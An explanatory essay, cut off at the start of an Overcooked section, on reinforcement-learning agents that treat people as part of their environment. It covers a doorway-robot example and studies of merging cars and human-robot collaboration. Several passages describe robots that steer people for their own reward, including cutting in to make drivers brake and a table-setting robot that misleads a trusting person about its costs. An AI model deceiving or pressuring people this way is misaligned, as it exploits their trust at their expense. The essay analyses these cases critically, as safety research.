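# Model-free reinforcement learning that treats people as part of the environment: what it misses and what follows for safety

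## How a learning agent comes to treat a person as part of its environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Model-free methods learn what to do directly from the rewards the agent receives, without learning a model that predicts how the world will change. Researchers have used these methods to train game players, robot arms, simulated cars and chat assistants.

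Many of these agents work near people. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent and its environment, so a person near the agent counts as part of the environment. That person's actions reach the agent only as changes in its surroundings, and nothing in the learning process represents what the person wants. This omission is often harmless, but the safety question is when it changes what the agent does.

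### Learning from reward

At each step, an agent receives a description of its situation, the state s, and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward r, a single number, and a new state s′. For a delivery robot in a hospital corridor, the state might include its position, speed and distance sensor readings. The actions are wheel commands, and the reward might be a positive number for each delivery.

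The transition function P(s′|s,a), also called the environment's dynamics, gives the probability of each next state after an action. The agent's policy π(a|s) gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. The states, actions, transition function and reward together make a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of what comes next depends only on the present state and action.

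The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Any pause that delays a reward therefore reduces its value to the agent, including a pause to let somebody pass.

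One family of model-free methods learns action values. The action value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In Q-learning, the best-known method of the family, the agent keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in the new state. The bracketed term is the difference between the step's observed value (the reward plus the best value available from s′) and the value the agent had expected. The step size η sets how much of that difference is added to the estimate. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes picks a random one, because it learns nothing about actions it never tries.

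Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and the method moves them in the direction that raises the expected return J:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) · Gₜ ]

After each run, this formula makes the actions that preceded a high return more likely. The transition function does not appear in it. The probability of a whole run is a product of policy terms and transition terms, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The transition terms do not contain θ, so they drop out of the gradient. The agent can therefore improve without knowing anything about how the world works.

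A model-based agent chooses actions by planning with a model of how the world responds, which it either learns or gets from its designers. A model-free agent learns to act without such a model. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses this distinction as the first division in its classification of reinforcement learning methods. According to *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction) by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), a model-free agent learns only what it needs for its task, while a model may carry over to situations the agent has never met. Model-free methods also tend to need many trials, as *Reinforcement Learning* notes, and when an agent learns around people, each trial involves a person.

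### Folding the person into the transition function

The boundary between agent and environment is a convention. Usually, anything the agent cannot set at will counts as part of the environment, which often includes a robot's motors and any person nearby. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021) notes in a footnote that an agent could in theory treat all input as sensory input and so as part of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* takes the same view in passing when it attributes variation in the length of chatbot conversations to randomness in the environment, meaning the user's responses.

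The step has an exact mathematical form. Start with a description that keeps the person separate. In state s the agent takes action a, the person takes action h, and the next state follows from both with probability P(s′|s,a,h). Write π_H(h|s) for the human policy, the probabilities with which the person takes each action in each situation. Now multiply the chance of each human action by the chance that it leads to s′, and add up:

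P̃(s′|s,a) = Σ_h π_H(h|s) P(s′|s,a,h)

The left-hand side no longer contains h. P̃ is an ordinary single-agent transition function, and the person affects it only by changing the transition probabilities. If the agent's reward depends on what the person does, the same averaging turns R(s,a,h) into an expected reward r̃(s,a).

Nothing is lost here as far as the agent's own reward goes. In the world with two actors, the value of any policy π satisfies

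V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_h π_H(h|s) [ R(s,a,h) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a,h) V(s′) ]

Carry out the sum over h first, and what remains is

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r̃(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P̃(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

which is the value of the same policy in the folded world. Every policy earns exactly as much in one as in the other, so the best policy is the same in both. A model-free learner never computes any of these sums. The person acts, the world moves on, and the next state that the agent records is already a sample from P̃.

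The derivation assumes that the person's policy, π_H, stays fixed and depends only on the state. These assumptions are weaker than they look, since they still allow the person to react to the robot. If someone sees the robot start forward and jumps back, the robot's movement is already part of the state in which the person acts.

### A robot at a doorway

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a doorway where a person is standing. It can wait until the person has gone through, or push on. If it pushes on, the person sees it coming and steps back with probability 0.95; otherwise the two collide. The numbers below are invented, and the last column is human utility, which measures how good or bad each outcome is for the person.

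| Outcome | Probability | Robot's reward | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | certain, if it waits | 7 | 0 |
| Robot pushes on, person steps back | 0.95, if it pushes | 10 | −4 |
| Robot pushes on, they collide | 0.05, if it pushes | −20 | −50 |

For the robot, pushing on is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, against 7 for waiting. It pushes.

With Q-learning, the robot learns this from experience. If each encounter is a single step with nothing after it, the update reduces to Q ← Q + η(r − Q). With η = 0.1 and an estimate of 8.5 for pushing, a clean pass raises the estimate to 8.65 and a collision lowers it to 5.65. There are nineteen clean passes for each collision, and nineteen rises of 0.15 cancel one fall of 2.85, so the average change is zero. Just after a collision the estimate is below 7, so the robot waits at doorways and pushes only in its random tries. Four clean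 passes bring the estimate back above 7, and the robot goes back to pushing.

The person loses an average of 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 50 = 6.3 from each push. Counting both parties, pushing is worth 8.5 − 6.3 = 2.2 and waiting is worth 7, so waiting is much better. The robot has correctly learned which action maximizes its own reward, but that reward doesn't include the person's losses.

An engineer could make this robot yield by raising the penalty for collisions, but the more reliably the person steps back, the larger the penalty has to be. With a penalty of c in place of 20, pushing is worth 9.5 − 0.05c, which falls below 7 only when c exceeds 50. If the person steps back 99 times in 100, the penalty has to exceed 290. If the person always steps back, the robot never incurs the penalty, so no penalty, however large, stops it from shoving them aside.

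A penalty for making someone step back works better. If the robot loses 4 from its reward each time the person gives way, and the collision penalty stays at 20, pushing is worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 20 = 4.7, so the robot waits. It would also wait for a person who always steps back, since a clean pass now gives a reward of only 6. But somebody has to know about the 4, because the robot's experience does not contain it.

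Two other people in the original person's place show why. One is willing and likes letting the robot through, so stepping back is worth 1 to them and a collision −45. The other is frightened of the robot, so stepping back is worth −30 and a collision −76. For both, as for the original person, stepping back is better than a collision by 46, and we assume that each steps back with probability 0.95. If the robot pushes on, it and the willing person together gain 7.2 on average, slightly more than if it waits. The robot and the frightened person together lose 23.8 on average.

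A model-free learner records only a sequence of states, actions, rewards and next states. The agent's policy, the human policy, the physics in P and the agent's reward function produce that sequence, and all four are the same whether the person is frightened or willing. The two cases therefore generate the same learning data with the same probabilities, and no algorithm that uses only those data can treat them differently except by luck. A camera could add the person's expression to the state, and the agent could then learn separate values for frightened and cheerful faces, but the value of pushing would be 8.5 for both. The expression would affect the learned values only if it helped to predict reward.

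The robot pushes because of its reward, not because its method is model-free. A model-based planner given the same reward also pushes, with either of two kinds of human model. The first is a black-box model, which is fitted to behaviour alone and doesn't assume that the person wants anything. It predicts that the person steps back 95 times in 100, so the planner computes 8.5 for pushing against 7 for waiting. The second is what Swamy and colleagues call a theory of mind, which assumes that the person acts, at least roughly, to achieve their own goals. The planner then represents the person's desire to avoid a collision, but uses it to predict that they will get out of the way, so the robot still pushes. By contrast, a plain Q-learner has no concept of a person, yet it waits if its reward is the sum of both parties' utilities. It receives 6 for a clean pass and −70 for a collision, which makes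 pushing worth 2.2, less than waiting.

Three questions about such a system are separate: whether its algorithm is model-free, whether it represents the person as an agent with goals, and whose interests its reward includes. In the doorway example, only changing the reward changes the robot's final choice. The algorithm affects how many people the robot bumps into while learning. How the robot represents the person affects how well it predicts them, but that makes no difference here only because the example gives the person one fixed habit, which simple counting predicts perfectly.

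### When the person remembers, learns or responds to the policy

Real people break the assumptions behind P̃ in several ways, and the damage differs.

A person whom the robot bumped yesterday may remember it and hesitate today, in a corridor that looks identical to the robot's sensors. The human policy then depends on a hidden condition z as well as on the state, so the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, varies with something the agent does not observe, and the Markov condition fails. To address this, *A behavioural transformer for effective collaboration* (2023) writes the human policy as π_H(h|s,z), infers a stand-in v for z from the robot's own history, and adds v to the state. With the enlarged state [s,v], the problem is again a single-agent Markov decision process, and the classical methods apply. This improves the agent's predictions, but the agent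 still treats the person as part of the environment, described by one more variable.

People also learn, so π_H drifts over the weeks. At each moment a correct P̃ exists, but the agent's estimates average over the person's past behaviour. A constant step size helps by giving older encounters less weight. At η = 0.1, an encounter loses half its weight after about seven more. However, the estimates then never settle, and a single collision, like the one at the doorway, can change the agent's behaviour for some time.

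A deeper problem arises when people respond to the agent's policy, that is, to what they expect it to do and not only to what they have seen it do. Suppose people step back from a sudden push 80% of the time if they expect the robot to give way, and 99% of the time if they expect it to push. For a robot that normally waits, a push has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it keeps waiting. For a robot that normally pushes, the expected reward is 9.7, so it keeps pushing. Each habit reinforces itself, and Q-learning can settle into either, depending on where it started. A robot that normally waits can't learn from a single exploratory push what reward it would get if people expected it to push.

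In policy-gradient methods, the same gap appears as a missing term. The standard formula omits the transition terms because it assumes they do not depend on θ. If the person responds to the policy, the folded transition function does depend on θ, so the true gradient includes an additional sum of terms ∇log P̃_θ(s′|s,a). Swamy and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated driver who reacts to the robot's plan. They note that such a driver does not strictly fit the environment that reinforcement learning assumes, because the environment changes with the current policy parameters.

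Experiments with real people show some of this happening. *Learn Task First or Learn Human Partner First* (Tao, Bowman and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot and a volunteer sharing a simulated balancing task, in which a ball rolled freely along a pendulum mounted on a vertical slider. One partner moved the slider up and down while the other turned the pendulum, and the volunteer used a joystick. The robot learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update can move the policy. Its state consisted of the ball's position, the pendulum's angle, the slider's position and the volunteer's current action. Its reward rose as the slider neared the middle of its rod, the pendulum came level and the ball approached the centre. The volunteer was therefore represented by one of the four numbers in the state and had no term in the reward.

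Tao and colleagues tested whether a robot should learn the task or its human partner first. They compared a robot that practised alone before the human joined, a robot that trained with the human from the easier subtasks upwards, and a robot that learned everything together with the human from the start. They ran each method twice, swapping the roles of robot and human, for six runs in total. After training, total error (a sum that mixes metres and radians) was between 0.82 and 2.04 in five runs and 6.26 in the other, where robot and human had learned everything together. That run never converged, and the team's performance began to fall. Their explanation is that the robot's random exploration frustrated the volunteer, whose mistakes then misled the robot. If so, the robot's learning process was worsening the human policy it had to adapt to.

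The evidence is thin. Each run had a single volunteer, so nobody can separate the effect of the training order from that of the person, and the other learn-together run, with the roles swapped, converged without trouble. Tao and colleagues also say that recent approaches treat humans as part of the environment, but they cite only one paper, on health informatics, which is little evidence of how common the practice is. One of their measurements is relevant to whose interests the reward reflects. They used the variance of the volunteer's actions as an index of effort and found 0.0096 in the failed run against 0.0020 in the run with the lowest error. They used this measure in judging the trained teams but did not include it in the robot's reward, so the volunteer's effort could influence learning only through its effect on the slider, the pendulum and the ball.

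Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) provide a cleaner case with a real robot arm in *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*. They mounted a tray with a simple maze on the arm and asked a human player and the robot to roll a ball into a hole. The player tilted the tray about one axis by remote control and the learning agent tilted it about the other, so neither could succeed alone. The agent's state consisted of the ball's position and velocity and the tray's two angles and their rates of change. It had no entry for the human, whose actions appeared only through the tray's tilt. The reward was +10 for reaching the goal and −1 at every other step. The agent used soft actor-critic, a model-free method that learns a policy and action values together and adds a bonus for varied behaviour.

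Seven players each trained an agent for 80 trials, all starting from the same partly trained agent. Each then played with their own agent and with four that other people had trained. Three players who did consistently well with their own agent did clearly worse with one of the borrowed ones. Another did badly with their own agent but, with a different borrowed one, matched the best scores anyone achieved. Each agent had adapted to an environment that consisted largely of one particular person, and its skill did not carry over reliably when someone else played with it. The group was small and the players were learning too, so the experiment can't show how much of each pair's success was due to the agent. But the results do suggest that when a person makes up most of an agent's environment, that environment changes with the person.

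### Interaction as a game for two

The alternative is to give the person a place of their own in the mathematics. The roboticist Anca Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, sets out interaction as a game with two players. The state x combines the state of the world, of the robot and of the human. The robot takes actions u_R and the human takes actions u_H, and each has a reward function that depends on both:

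r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) for the robot, and r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H) for the human.

The parameters θ_R and θ_H represent the robot's and the person's objectives, and neither player necessarily knows the other's. The earlier description folded the human policy into the environment and took it as given. Here the policy results from the person trying to do well by r_H, so a planner can work out how the person would act in a situation, or towards a robot, that is new to both the planner and the person.

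Dragan gives three reasons why a robot can rarely solve the game outright: the computation is intractable, games in which the players have different rewards tend to have many equilibria and the robot can't tell which one the person has in mind, and people do not make everyday decisions by solving games. Her group has used approximations instead. The crudest assumes that the person shares the robot's reward and will play their part in the best joint plan. People depart from that plan almost at once, but the assumption is still useful if the robot replans after each departure. In an online study, 234 participants worked on route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned than when it kept to its original plan.

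A more realistic approximation lets the person have different goals and assumes that they take the robot's plan as given and choose the best response to it. The robot then searches for the plan that turns out best once the person has responded:

u_H*(u_R) = arg max R_H(x⁰, u_R, u_H), the maximum being over u_H

u_R* = arg max R_R(x⁰, u_R, u_H*(u_R)), the maximum being over u_R

Here R_H and R_R are the two players' total rewards from the starting state x⁰. The human now has goals, and the robot accounts for its influence on what they do, but the quantity in the second line is still the robot's own reward, R_R. In the doorway example, representing the person as an agent makes the robot more confident about pushing past them. The person's best response to a push is to step back, which gives them −4 rather than −50, so the robot expects 10 for pushing, more than the 8.5 it would really get.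 It expects this whatever the collision penalty, because in its model the collision never happens.

In another of Dragan's examples, a robot hands an object to a person who then has to put it down somewhere, and the reward for both is the person's physical comfort. In the model, people are short-sighted and choose whichever grip is comfortable at the handover, even if it means twisting an arm later. The robot therefore presents the object so that the grip that feels natural at first is also a good one for putting it down. It anticipates and steers the person's choice just as the doorway robot does, but here it does so for the person's comfort.

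Dragan argues that a robot meant to help somebody should optimise for what that person wants, using their behaviour as evidence of it, rather than for a reward the designer fixed in advance. Assistance games make this idea precise. In her model of that evidence, the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its total reward for the person, so only differences in reward between the options the person had affect the result. If the person steps back once the robot has pushed on, this shows that they prefer stepping back to a collision, and the difference in reward was 46 for both the willing person and the frightened one. It doesn't show how either would have compared being pushed past with being left in peace, because neither had that choice. Dragan also counts physical corrections and spoken orders as evidence, and a person who tells the robot to wait gives evidence about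 that comparison.

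## A robot car merging in front of a human driver

The person in the doorway had one fixed habit, which a robot could learn by counting. A driver's behavior on a busy road is harder to learn because it depends on what the car beside them does first. The driver may brake for a car that moves firmly into the gap ahead but drive past one that waits. A learning car that has only ever waited therefore has no record of anyone making room for it.

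Swamy and colleagues tested this difficulty in simulation. They compared a model-free learner, planners with a black-box human model, and a planner with a theory-of-mind model. To their knowledge, nobody had compared all three approaches before.

### The road and the simulated driver

The robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, ahead of a human-driven car in the middle or left lane. Farther on, two trucks occupy the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. It can let the driver go by and pull in behind, or it can merge in front and rely on the driver to slow down. Its reward rises with forward progress and falls if it hits something, strays onto a lane boundary or leaves the road. Merging in front brings a higher reward because waiting slows the robot's progress.

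Swamy and colleagues chose this layout after an earlier one proved too easy. There, the robot came up behind the human-driven car and tried to get it to move aside. Even when the robot predicted the driver's behavior wrongly, it usually still expected the driver to move aside, so it chose the right plan anyway. With the trucks, the robot does well only if it can predict how its movements will affect the driver.

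The driver is also a program. It has access to the robot car's plan for the next five steps and computes its best response over that period, with penalties for being close to the robot car, being close to a lane edge, making slow progress, accelerating or turning sharply, and leaving the road. It takes the first action of that response and then plans again.

### Five ways to learn the merge

The model-free learner used PPO, like the robot in the balancing task. It did not plan ahead or predict the driver's next move. Swamy and colleagues capped the penalties for crashes and cut crashed runs short, so that a few bad runs would not dominate the learning signal.

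The other four learners plan using a model of how a car responds to steering and acceleration. At every step they search for the plan with the highest total reward and carry out its first action. To score a plan they need a prediction of what the driver will do, and they differ in where they get it.

Three of them use a black-box model, a small neural network f that takes the recent history and present state of both cars, together with a candidate plan for the robot, and outputs the driver's actions:

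u_H = f(H_R, H_H, x_R, x_H, u_R)

H_R and H_H are the two histories. The off-policy version trains f once, on data from drives in which the robot held a constant speed near the driver. A planner using f will steer the cars into situations that the training data did not cover. Errors then compound, and a network with error rate ε on test data can build up errors of order εT² over T steps.

The on-policy version is meant to correct this by repeatedly planning with the current network, driving, adding the new data and refitting. The idealised version adds data that no real robot could collect. As a stand-in for perfect exploration, Swamy and colleagues computed the best plan against the true driver program, ran it from various starting positions and mixed the results with the on-policy data. They suggest that recordings of people driving around each other could sometimes serve the same purpose.

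The fifth learner has a theory-of-mind model. It assumes that the driver maximizes a reward R_H, a weighted sum of features such as progress and distance from other cars, and it has to find the weights θ_H. It does so by inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In the version that Sadigh (2017) sets out in her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the probability of a course of action follows the same exponential rule as in Dragan's model:

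P(u_H | x⁰, θ_H) = exp R_H(x⁰, u_R, u_H) / ∫ exp R_H(x⁰, u_R, ũ_H) dũ_H

The integral covers everything the driver could have done instead, and the method picks the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. If a driver slows down to keep clear of another car, the fit raises the weight on distance relative to the weight on speed. Sadigh fitted her weights to demonstrations from one person in a driving simulator. Swamy and colleagues fitted theirs to the driver program's responses to another vehicle on various courses.

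Both kinds of planner first trained on data of the driver alone on the road. This taught them basics such as staying in lane and reaching the speed limit, but the data contained no examples of anyone reacting to another car.

### Who learned to merge in front

The theory-of-mind planner merged in front of the driver before it had any data on the driver's reactions, and improved further as data came in. The off-policy and on-policy black-box planners let the driver pass and pulled in behind, even with more data. Swamy and colleagues report that, with idealised exploration, the black-box planner matched the theory-of-mind planner's performance on about ten times as much data, but on average still waited for the driver to pass. PPO needed several orders of magnitude more data than the planners and fell far short of the successful ones' performance.

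At the outset, both kinds of model made almost the same predictions. They differed in how those predictions changed when the robot's plan changed, and a planner that improves its plan by small adjustments depends on exactly that. For a driver who chooses the best response u_H*, Sadigh derives this sensitivity from the fact that the slope of R_H is zero at its maximum. Differentiating that condition with respect to the robot's plan gives

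∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

An invented example makes the formula easier to read. Let m be how far the robot moves into the driver's lane, from 0 to 1, and b how hard the driver brakes. Suppose the driver dislikes braking and also dislikes being crowded, with weight w on the crowding:

R_H = −b² − w(m − b)²

The driver's best response is b* = wm/(1 + w), and its sensitivity to m is w/(1 + w). The driver brakes half as much as the robot intrudes when w = 1, and the robot has no influence on the driver's braking when w = 0.

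Suppose all the data come from a driver alone on the road, so m is always 0. This driver's best response is b = 0 whatever w is, so the data cannot determine w. A theory-of-mind model that happens to start with w above zero will predict that the driver makes room. A neural network fitted to the same data learns to predict no braking, and the data contain no information about how braking changes with m. In the simulation, the network's predicted braking barely changed with m, so the black-box planners calculated no gain from edging forward.

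The off-policy data contained reactions, but only mild ones, which correspond to small values of m in the example. A few such cases are enough to determine w, and the formula then extends to a full merge at m = 1. The network has no such formula and didn't extend the pattern.

On-policy training failed because the planner's caution kept it from collecting the data it needed about merging. The network predicted that the driver would not yield, so the planner waited. With no one cutting in, the driver drove past without yielding, and the new data matched the prediction. Each round of training improved the network's predictions only for drives in which the robot waits. The network could be nearly perfect on every recorded drive and still fail to predict how the driver would react to a merge.

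The theory-of-mind planner escaped this trap partly because of its starting point. Swamy and colleagues say that if the planner had started with a different initial model and off-policy data that contained no influence, it would have looked the same as the failed black-box planners, and even on-policy data might not have fixed this. The theory gives a reason to expect that the robot can influence the driver before any data shows it. Without that expectation, a real robot would have to cut in front of people to find out whether they brake.

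### Weak points in the comparison

PPO's poor performance is weak evidence about how a robot should represent people. The planners were given the vehicle dynamics and could search for a plan during the drive, while PPO had to learn both how to steer and how to deal with the driver. Merging into a small gap takes precise control, which the random noise PPO adds to its actions rarely produces. Swamy and colleagues also used the default settings of a standard PPO implementation. Researchers have since trained driving policies by self-play on a very large scale, so the result does not show that model-free methods cannot learn to merge. The comparison between the black-box and theory-of-mind planners has fewer confounds, since both used the same dynamics, planning and initial training data.

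The driver program caused another difficulty for PPO because it responds to what the robot is going to do, just as people step back more readily from a robot that they expect will push. Two policies that steer identically now but differ a second later will therefore get different responses from the driver. The robot's plan and the driver's response also depend on each other.

Swamy and colleagues avoided this circularity by having the driver respond to a robot plan generated on the assumption that the driver would keep a constant velocity. However, they do not say what generates the plan. If it is the policy being trained, the driver's behaviour still changes with every update.

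Swamy and colleagues assume that the human driver can see the robot car's plan. No real driver can, and they call the assumption very strong. Sadigh defends it for short plans because a driver can extrapolate a car's movement a little way ahead. The comparison involved no real drivers, so it can't show how well that defence holds. The theory-of-mind model had an even greater advantage in the main test, because the program being modelled matched its assumptions exactly, including the features in the reward.

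### Drivers who do not fit the theory

To remove that advantage, Swamy and colleagues altered the driver program in eight ways without changing the theory-of-mind model's assumptions. One driver had blind spots, another looked only one step ahead, and another swerved away as soon as the robot angled slightly towards its lane. A fourth disliked having a car in its blind spot, a fifth minded cars ahead and behind more than cars alongside, and a sixth could accelerate and turn only half as hard. A panicking driver went slowly and stopped whenever a car came within two car lengths behind it, and an aggressive one tried to get in front of the robot. They left PPO out of these tests because it had performed so much worse.

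The theory-of-mind planner did better at first with all these drivers. With enough data, the black-box planner caught up in most cases but did not surpass it, even with idealised data where possible. Swamy and colleagues had expected a flexible model to do better eventually, since it can fit behaviour that the theory rules out.

The theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down to avoid a collision, so the planner merged in front. An accurate prediction would have made merging look bad over the planner's short horizon, but merging earned more reward over the whole drive. The false prediction therefore offset the error from planning over a short horizon. Swamy and colleagues warn that the two errors could add up in another environment.

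They also tested models trained on the original driver on the altered ones, without retraining. The theory-of-mind model generally transferred better. Three of the changes made the driver slower, and the theory-of-mind planner's merge earned more reward than it had with the original driver, while the black-box model predicted poorly because the behaviour was unlike its training data. The theory-of-mind planner also did better with the aggressive driver and the one with blind spots. The driver who protected its blind spot and the one who swerved early behaved much like the original, and both planners performed about as well as before.

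All these scores measure the robot's reward and leave out the burden a merge places on the other driver. If the robot merges in front of an aggressive driver who does not slow down as predicted, the merge counts as a success as long as the robot makes good progress without too many penalties.

### Putting a driver's goals to the car's own use

The theory-of-mind planner in this comparison builds on earlier work on real people's reactions. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues objected to cars that treat other drivers as moving obstacles and just keep out of their way. Such a car can wait for a gap that never comes. Dragan's examples are cars that never manage to merge onto a highway or that get stuck at a four-way stop. A car can do better if its plan accounts for how the driver would best respond to it.

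Sadigh's dissertation describes a test in which ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. In the control condition, the robot car's reward covered ordinary driving aims such as speed and avoiding collisions. In the other condition, the researchers added a term for an effect on the human driver. One term penalised the square of the driver's speed, so the robot merged in front of the drivers, and they drove significantly slower than in the control condition. Another term rewarded the robot if the driver moved to one side, so it straddled two lanes and the drivers went round it in the third.

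At an intersection, the robot's reward was higher if the person crossed first. The planner had the robot back up slightly, which made it safer for the person to go, and significantly more people went first than in the control condition. The planner found this behavior by searching for higher reward, as it had with the merge and the blocked lanes, without anyone programming reversing as a signal.

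The planner used the same model of what drivers want when it backed up as when it cut in front of people to make them brake. In each case, it used the driver's wish to avoid a collision to predict which movement would produce the reaction that would earn it reward. Backing up looks considerate and may well have suited the driver in that situation, but the reward did not include human utility, and changing the reward was enough to switch the planner from one kind of behaviour to the other.

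Sadigh later argued in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that this kind of influence makes cars more assertive and efficient, and in many settings safer. In one of her examples, a car calls off a merge when it detects that the other driver is distracted. Her argument holds when the car and the driver share a goal, as they usually do in avoiding a crash. When their goals conflict, as over who has to brake, better prediction only helps the car achieve its own goal.

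A car can also influence drivers in order to learn about them. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, had the robot inch forward at an intersection to see how the other driver would react. The robot keeps a belief b over possible drivers, such as attentive and distracted ones, and adds the expected fall in its uncertainty to its reward:

λ [ H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) ] + r_R

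H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and λ sets the weight given to information. This gives the robot an incentive to explore, which the on-policy black-box planner lacked, and it identified drivers' styles much better than passive observation did. The ordinary reward r_R stays in the sum partly so that the car keeps avoiding collisions while it probes. The formula does not count the burden on a driver who brakes because the car has nudged into their lane to gather information.

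### Adding the driver's costs to the objective

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that as planners became better at anticipating people, cars that had been too timid began to "cut people off". Dragan, who had worked on the earlier planner, was one of the authors. They kept the driver who makes a best response and changed what the car minimises:

C_R = C_self + λ_c · max{0, C_H − C_alt}

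C_self is the car's usual cost, C_H is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is what the driver's cost would have been in some fairer situation. The weight λ_c sets how much the difference between C_H and C_alt counts in the car's total cost. The total rises if the plan leaves the driver worse off than in the alternative, but it does not fall if the plan leaves them better off.

In a one-tenth-scale simulation where both cars started at 0.85 metres per second, a selfish car (λ_c = 0) merged into a small gap and made the driver brake. As λ_c rose, the car left more space, until the driver could keep their speed. When both cars started at 0.9 metres per second, the courteous car merged behind the driver. At an intersection, the selfish car turned left across an oncoming driver's path and made them brake, while the courteous car waited.

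How courteous the car is also depends on C_alt. Sun and colleagues tried three alternatives: the car is not on the road, the car does everything it can to help the driver, or the car carries on as before. The choice made no difference in most of their scenarios, but it did when a driver wanted to turn right in front of the approaching car. Under the first two alternatives, the car slowed down and let the driver go. Under the third, the car went first, because the driver would have had to wait anyway. The formula doesn't determine which alternative is the right standard, because that depends on what road users owe each other.

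Sun and colleagues also fitted reward functions to recorded highway traffic. Including a courtesy term brought the predicted paths significantly closer to the real ones, which suggests that human drivers give some weight to the trouble they cause others.

A black-box model may predict that the driver will brake, but only a theory-of-mind model contains a C_H for the car to take into account. As at the doorway, though, a model that predicts behaviour can miss what the person minds. In the invented example, suppose that the driver also resents being cut off, which subtracts km from their reward. The driver cannot change m, so their best braking response is still wm/(1 + w) whatever k is. Inverse reinforcement learning from braking alone therefore cannot recover k, and the car needs k to be courteous. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the car has access to the driver's true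 costs.

### Robots that exploit trust

The planners described so far account for what people want. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, also accounted for what people believe. They considered a person who does not know the robot's objective and tries to work it out from the robot's actions.

In the main example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. In each round, either of them can carry up to two plates, but they can't both carry plates at once. Carrying u plates subtracts 0.2u² from the robot's reward and 0.25u² from the person's, and at the end both receive 1 for every plate on the table. If the robot's penalty factor is θ, carrying two plates in a round is worth 2 − 4θ to it and carrying one is worth 1 − θ, so it prefers two whenever θ is below 1/3. A person who trusts the robot to act straightforwardly will therefore take a single plate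 as a sign that θ is at least 1/3, when it is actually 0.2.

| The person | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's costs | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Does not know them and trusts the robot | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot brings one plate, which persuades the person to carry the next two. The robot gains 0.4 and the person loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. If the person begins with no idea of the robot's costs, the robot gets the same result even against a fully rational person who knows it may be trying to mislead them. But if people already have good reason to think the robot's costs are low, a rational person is not misled and the robot carries all four plates, while a trusting person still carries two.

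Losey and Sadigh solve the robot's side of this problem by turning it back into a single-agent Markov decision process. Its state is (x, θ_H, b), where x is the number of plates on the table, θ_H represents the person's objective and b is the person's belief about the robot. The robot's actions change b predictably, and b determines what the person does next. This model represents the person's goals and beliefs in detail, but it still treats the person as part of the transition function and their belief as another quantity for the robot to change in useful ways.

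That doesn't always hurt the person. In a second simulation, a robot and a simulated person pushed a table towards a goal, and the person at first greatly underestimated how much weight the robot's objective gave to effort. The robot first pulled the table away from the goal, which convinced the person to take over. Both did better than when the robot acted as if the person already knew its objective. When the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, however, the pulling wasted effort, and the simpler strategies could do better.

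Losey and Sadigh then asked ten volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped. The other began by pushing the pendulum off balance so that the person would do more of the work, which might be useful in rehabilitation, where patients can rely too much on a machine. This second robot followed a simple rule inspired by the trust model instead of computing an optimal plan, so the study is more a test of whether such behaviour affects people than a test of the planner. With the second robot, the volunteers were active for more of the time and the pendulum was upright for less of it. They rated their understanding of the two robots about equally, at 5.05 out of 7 for the unbalancing one and 5.45 for the helpful one. But they were much less likely to think that the unbalancing robot was meant to keep the pendulum upright, although it was.

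## Cooking with a human partner in Overcooked

The doorway robot and the selfish merging car both gained reward by making somebody else worse off. When the person and the agent receive the same reward, that conflict disappears in theory, but the agent still has to work with somebody whose habits it does not know.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and both score for every soup that either of them serves. Every learning agent they tested with people treated its partner purely as part of the environment. All but the best had practised only with agents like themselves.

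### The kitchen and its cooks

The kitchen is a small grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup they serve earns 20 points for both. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with the object in front of it.

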